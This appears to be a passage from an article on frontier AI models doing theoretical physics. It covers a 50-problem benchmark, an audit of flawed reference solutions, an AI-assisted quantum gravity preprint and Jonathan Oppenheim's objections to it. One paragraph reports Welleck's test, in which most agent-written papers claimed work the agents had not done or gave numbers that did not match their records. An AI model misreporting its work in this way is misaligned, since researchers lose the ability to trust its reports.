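Astra's answers cost an average of $2.33 each with web search. Chandra and colleagues infer from the small differences between the columns that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. With one run per problem, differences of a few problems could be due to chance. GLM did worse with web search largely because an early sign error spread through a set of linked questions.

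### From 60 per cent to 49 out of 50

Raju showed preliminary results in September, when the leading models could solve about 60 per cent of the problems. Astra was released before the full set was ready, and its first score was nearly 90 per cent. The organizers then gave it the experts' solutions to the problems it had missed and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra's reply was that the experts were mistaken. The experts found and corrected subtle errors in their own work, and in each of these cases Astra's answer was right. Tabarrok (2026) named his blog post *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* after this episode.

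The final score of 49 implies that about five of the 50 expert solutions had been wrong. Rechecking only the answers on which the model and the expert disagree can only raise the model's score, because a mistake they share would go unnoticed. That seems a minor worry here, since the answers are specific numbers and both would have to make the same mistake.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) describes an audit of six widely used benchmarks by specialists. Most of the supposed model errors they examined came from wrong reference solutions, faulty grading or ambiguous questions. After corrections, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the physics part of one well-known test rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent. On CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, the model scored 32 per cent in published rankings and 94.4 per cent in the audit. These two figures are not directly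 comparable, because the audit counted a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeded and left out questions the auditors rejected. Even so, low scores had led many people to underestimate the models.

With web access, Astra failed only one problem, which all the other models also failed. The task was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution stretches the meaning of some terms in the question. Without web access, Astra failed three more problems, two of which it wrongly declared impossible.

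These results count against behnamoh's other charge, that the graviton paper showed off a "one-in-a-million" success. Newer models, at least, now routinely succeed at calculations of this kind. Von Hippel's comparison was right about the type of work, since Chandra and colleagues say that supervisors often assign such exercises to beginning graduate students. By autumn, however, the best models were doing it more reliably than the experts who wrote the problems, and Chandra and colleagues no longer think some of the problems are suitable as first research projects if the aim is to obtain the result.

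The benchmark is less useful for judging Krys's estimate that the graviton extension would have taken leading researchers weeks or months, because its problems are much smaller. A test with numerical answers also does not show whether a model can find a short formula when nobody knows that one exists. The outlier condition in the graviton paper remains better evidence on that question than any score.

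### What physicists say is left for people

Kagan-Kans interviewed Raju and six other theorists, all of whom said that AI was beginning to transform their field. Juan Maldacena, who later helped test matrix theory with the graviton formula, uses OpenAI's models for calculations and literature searches. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin keeps agents running around the clock. He had written one of the faulty benchmark solutions, and now has Astra check about one of his old papers a day, nearly always getting some comment back. Karch is a coauthor of the benchmark paper, and OpenAI gives him an expensive subscription for free.

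Raju told Kagan-Kans that there will be no second version. He thinks the models can now do the hardest well-defined calculations that people can do, and that open research problems cannot serve as a test because nobody has the answers. Kagan-Kans adds that physics, unlike mathematics, depends on experiment, and that its largest questions are so open that it is unclear how quickly AI can help with them. Physicists might spend less time calculating and more on concepts.

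Chandra and colleagues write that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in a project, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and made that question calculable. If the problem proves too hard, a good researcher switches to a simpler one that is just as interesting. In their experience, current agents do not do this well, and when asked for new problems, the agents dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues say that they cannot quantify these impressions and that others may have had different experiences.

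The gluon and graviton work is a partial counterexample, because GPT-5.2 Pro twice turned to an easier problem, a smaller region where the amplitude has a short form, though for gravitons the user had to prompt it. The models can evidently simplify a problem this way within a calculation. Choosing a different question altogether is harder, and the published record of the two papers has no clear example of it.

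After supervising Claude closely on an earlier project, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz let the model look for problems that suited it. He describes this work in *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), another guest post for Anthropic. The search led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were correct but, at first, of little scientific interest. Schwartz then worked with specialists in those fields to direct the toolkit towards questions they cared about.

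In a separate essay (Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*), the benchmark auditor gives a historical example of this skill. In 1983, Robert Laughlin explained a puzzling effect that involved far too many interacting electrons for a direct calculation. He guessed a wavefunction with the right symmetry and limiting behaviour, and later won a Nobel Prize for the work. The hard part was seeing which simplification would keep the relevant physics. Sous also reports that models working on a research project still drift, make inconsistent choices and forget what they have already established.

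*Into the Unknown* (Welleck 2026) describes a test in which nine AI agents each received 15 scientific papers, with a direction for further research from each, and had to write the follow-up papers on their own. Scientists at US national laboratories had proposed the directions and listed the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. None of the 135 follow-up papers met all the conditions, and 114 also failed an integrity check, usually because they reported work the agent had not done or numbers that did not match its own records.

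This is close to what the user asked of GPT-5.2 Pro in February. The subjects in Welleck's test were mostly computational and experimental fields, such as plasma physics and materials science, where an agent has more chances to invent data than in a symbolic proof. But the graviton draft also contained a claim about soft gravitons that the conversation did not support, and five physicists were there to remove it. The difference between 49 out of 50 and none out of 135 supports Lupsasca's remark about the gluon and graviton work that the bottleneck has moved to asking questions and checking the output. It also supports Krys's view that deciding what to question was the hardest part of the gluon paper.

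### A quantum theory of gravity from null cones

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), a preprint that appeared on 25 November, is much more ambitious than any of these calculations. It proposes a quantum version of Einstein's theory in four dimensions, for spacetimes without matter. Its only author, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, works at Stanford and, according to *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026), also on OpenAI's reasoning team.

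In the acknowledgements, Chandrasekaran credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to develop several calculations and proofs through detailed exchanges over "many months". OpenAI published the model's safety documentation only on 3 September, so he probably had access before its release. The exchanges used about 400 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. That is more than ten times what Astra used on all 50 benchmark problems, if both totals count tokens the same way. He does not say which steps came from the model.

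Chandrasekaran starts with a causal diamond, the region that signals from an earlier event can reach and from which signals can still reach a later one. Two null cones, the surfaces that light rays trace out, form its boundary. Einstein's equations include constraints, conditions that the gravitational field must satisfy at any moment, and these become manageable on null cones. He first solves them in the classical theory, then turns the remaining variables into quantum operators and joins neighbouring diamonds by summing over the states on their shared boundary.

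He claims several consequences:

- Each sum over intermediate states is finite.
- A diamond of limited size has only finitely many independent quantum states.
- The theory gives the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole, along with a correction that Ashoke Sen had obtained by another method.
- Einstein's equations, with the first quantum corrections, emerge at low energies.

As a check, Chandrasekaran calculates the amplitude for a pair of gravitons to appear and disappear on a null cone. The result is finite, although the usual expansion in powers of Newton's constant gives infinity. A simple integral shows how this can happen. For any positive g, the integral of 1/(x(1 + gx)) from 1 to infinity is ln((1 + g)/g), which is about 4.6 for g = 0.01. But if we expand in powers of g before integrating, the first term is the integral of 1/x, which is infinite. The finite result is encouraging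 for this one amplitude, but it does not establish that the whole theory is consistent.

### Oppenheim's objections

Jonathan Oppenheim responded the next day in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026). He has a stake in the question because he works on a rival approach, a "postquantum" theory in which gravity remains classical. He calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist and considers the classical part of the paper sound, but he does not think the paper comes close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity.

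Some of Oppenheim's objections apply to any attempt to quantize a classical theory by turning its variables into operators. The order in which two variables are multiplied matters in quantum physics but not in classical physics, so one classical theory can lead to several quantum ones. Solving the constraints before quantization avoids some notorious difficulties, but there is more than one way to solve them, and Oppenheim expects the quantum theory to depend on the choice. He also expects it to differ from the theory obtained by imposing the constraints after quantization. Chandrasekaran does not compare the two.

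Oppenheim's more specific objections concern the main results. He says Chandrasekaran assumes that a certain trace is finite in order to show that a diamond has finitely many states. A trace adds up contributions from all the states, so this comes close to assuming the conclusion. The entropy result depends on this step and uses an older mathematical argument instead of counting the black hole's states directly.

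Oppenheim's second specific objection is that Chandrasekaran postulates diffeomorphism invariance, the principle that physics must not depend on how anyone labels the points of spacetime, but never shows that a theory satisfying his axioms exists. Chandrasekaran writes in his introduction that an appendix demonstrates that his version of gravity satisfies those axioms, so they disagree about whether the appendix succeeds. This matters because he uses the invariance to derive the finite number of states.

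The third concerns the recovery of Einstein's equations. According to Oppenheim, this relies on a Hamiltonian, the operator that governs change in time, that Chandrasekaran never constructs. To calculate the first quantum corrections, Chandrasekaran takes a family of classical solutions that already obey Einstein's equations and averages over a small quantum spread in their starting conditions. Quantum changes to the time evolution itself enter only at the next order. The calculation is reasonable if a suitable quantum Hamiltonian exists, but it cannot show that one does.

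Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude agents to list known obstacles to this type of quantization and check the paper against them. They listed 21 and judged that the paper solves one, sidesteps seven, deals with six by assumption and does not mention the other seven. He published the agents' work but did not check every detail. The tally is weaker evidence than his own arguments because it depends on how the agents divided up the obstacles. A news search found no public reply from Chandrasekaran, though he may have answered somewhere less visible. For now, the three specific objections are enough reason to treat the paper as a proposal with unproven steps, but they do not show that the approach must fail.

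### Checking an answer and checking a theory

The nine-loop amplitude has one correct value. Physicists can calculate it by two independent methods, and a specialist who did neither calculation can check it against known limits. Before physicists can calculate with a proposed theory, they have to establish that it is consistent. Agreement with known results is limited evidence for such a theory, because anyone who builds a theory of black holes knows in advance which entropy it should give.

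Oppenheim points out that mathematicians can have a computer verify AI-written proofs in the language Lean, but physicists have no comparable way to check a theory. Lean could check some of Chandrasekaran's mathematics if somebody translated it, but not whether his axioms describe gravity. Krys read the 110-page transcript published for the graviton paper, but nobody could read 400 million tokens of exchanges with Astra, so publishing them would help less.

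Of the claims made in March, Chandrasekaran's paper is most relevant to the ambition that AI Productivity attributed to Lupsasca, which was to have a mathematically sound theory of quantum gravity by the end of 2026. A physicist with ties to OpenAI did produce a candidate before that deadline, but if Oppenheim is right, it is not yet sound. The paper does not affect Krys's and von Hippel's judgments of the gluon proof, because they were assessing a finished calculation that others could check line by line.
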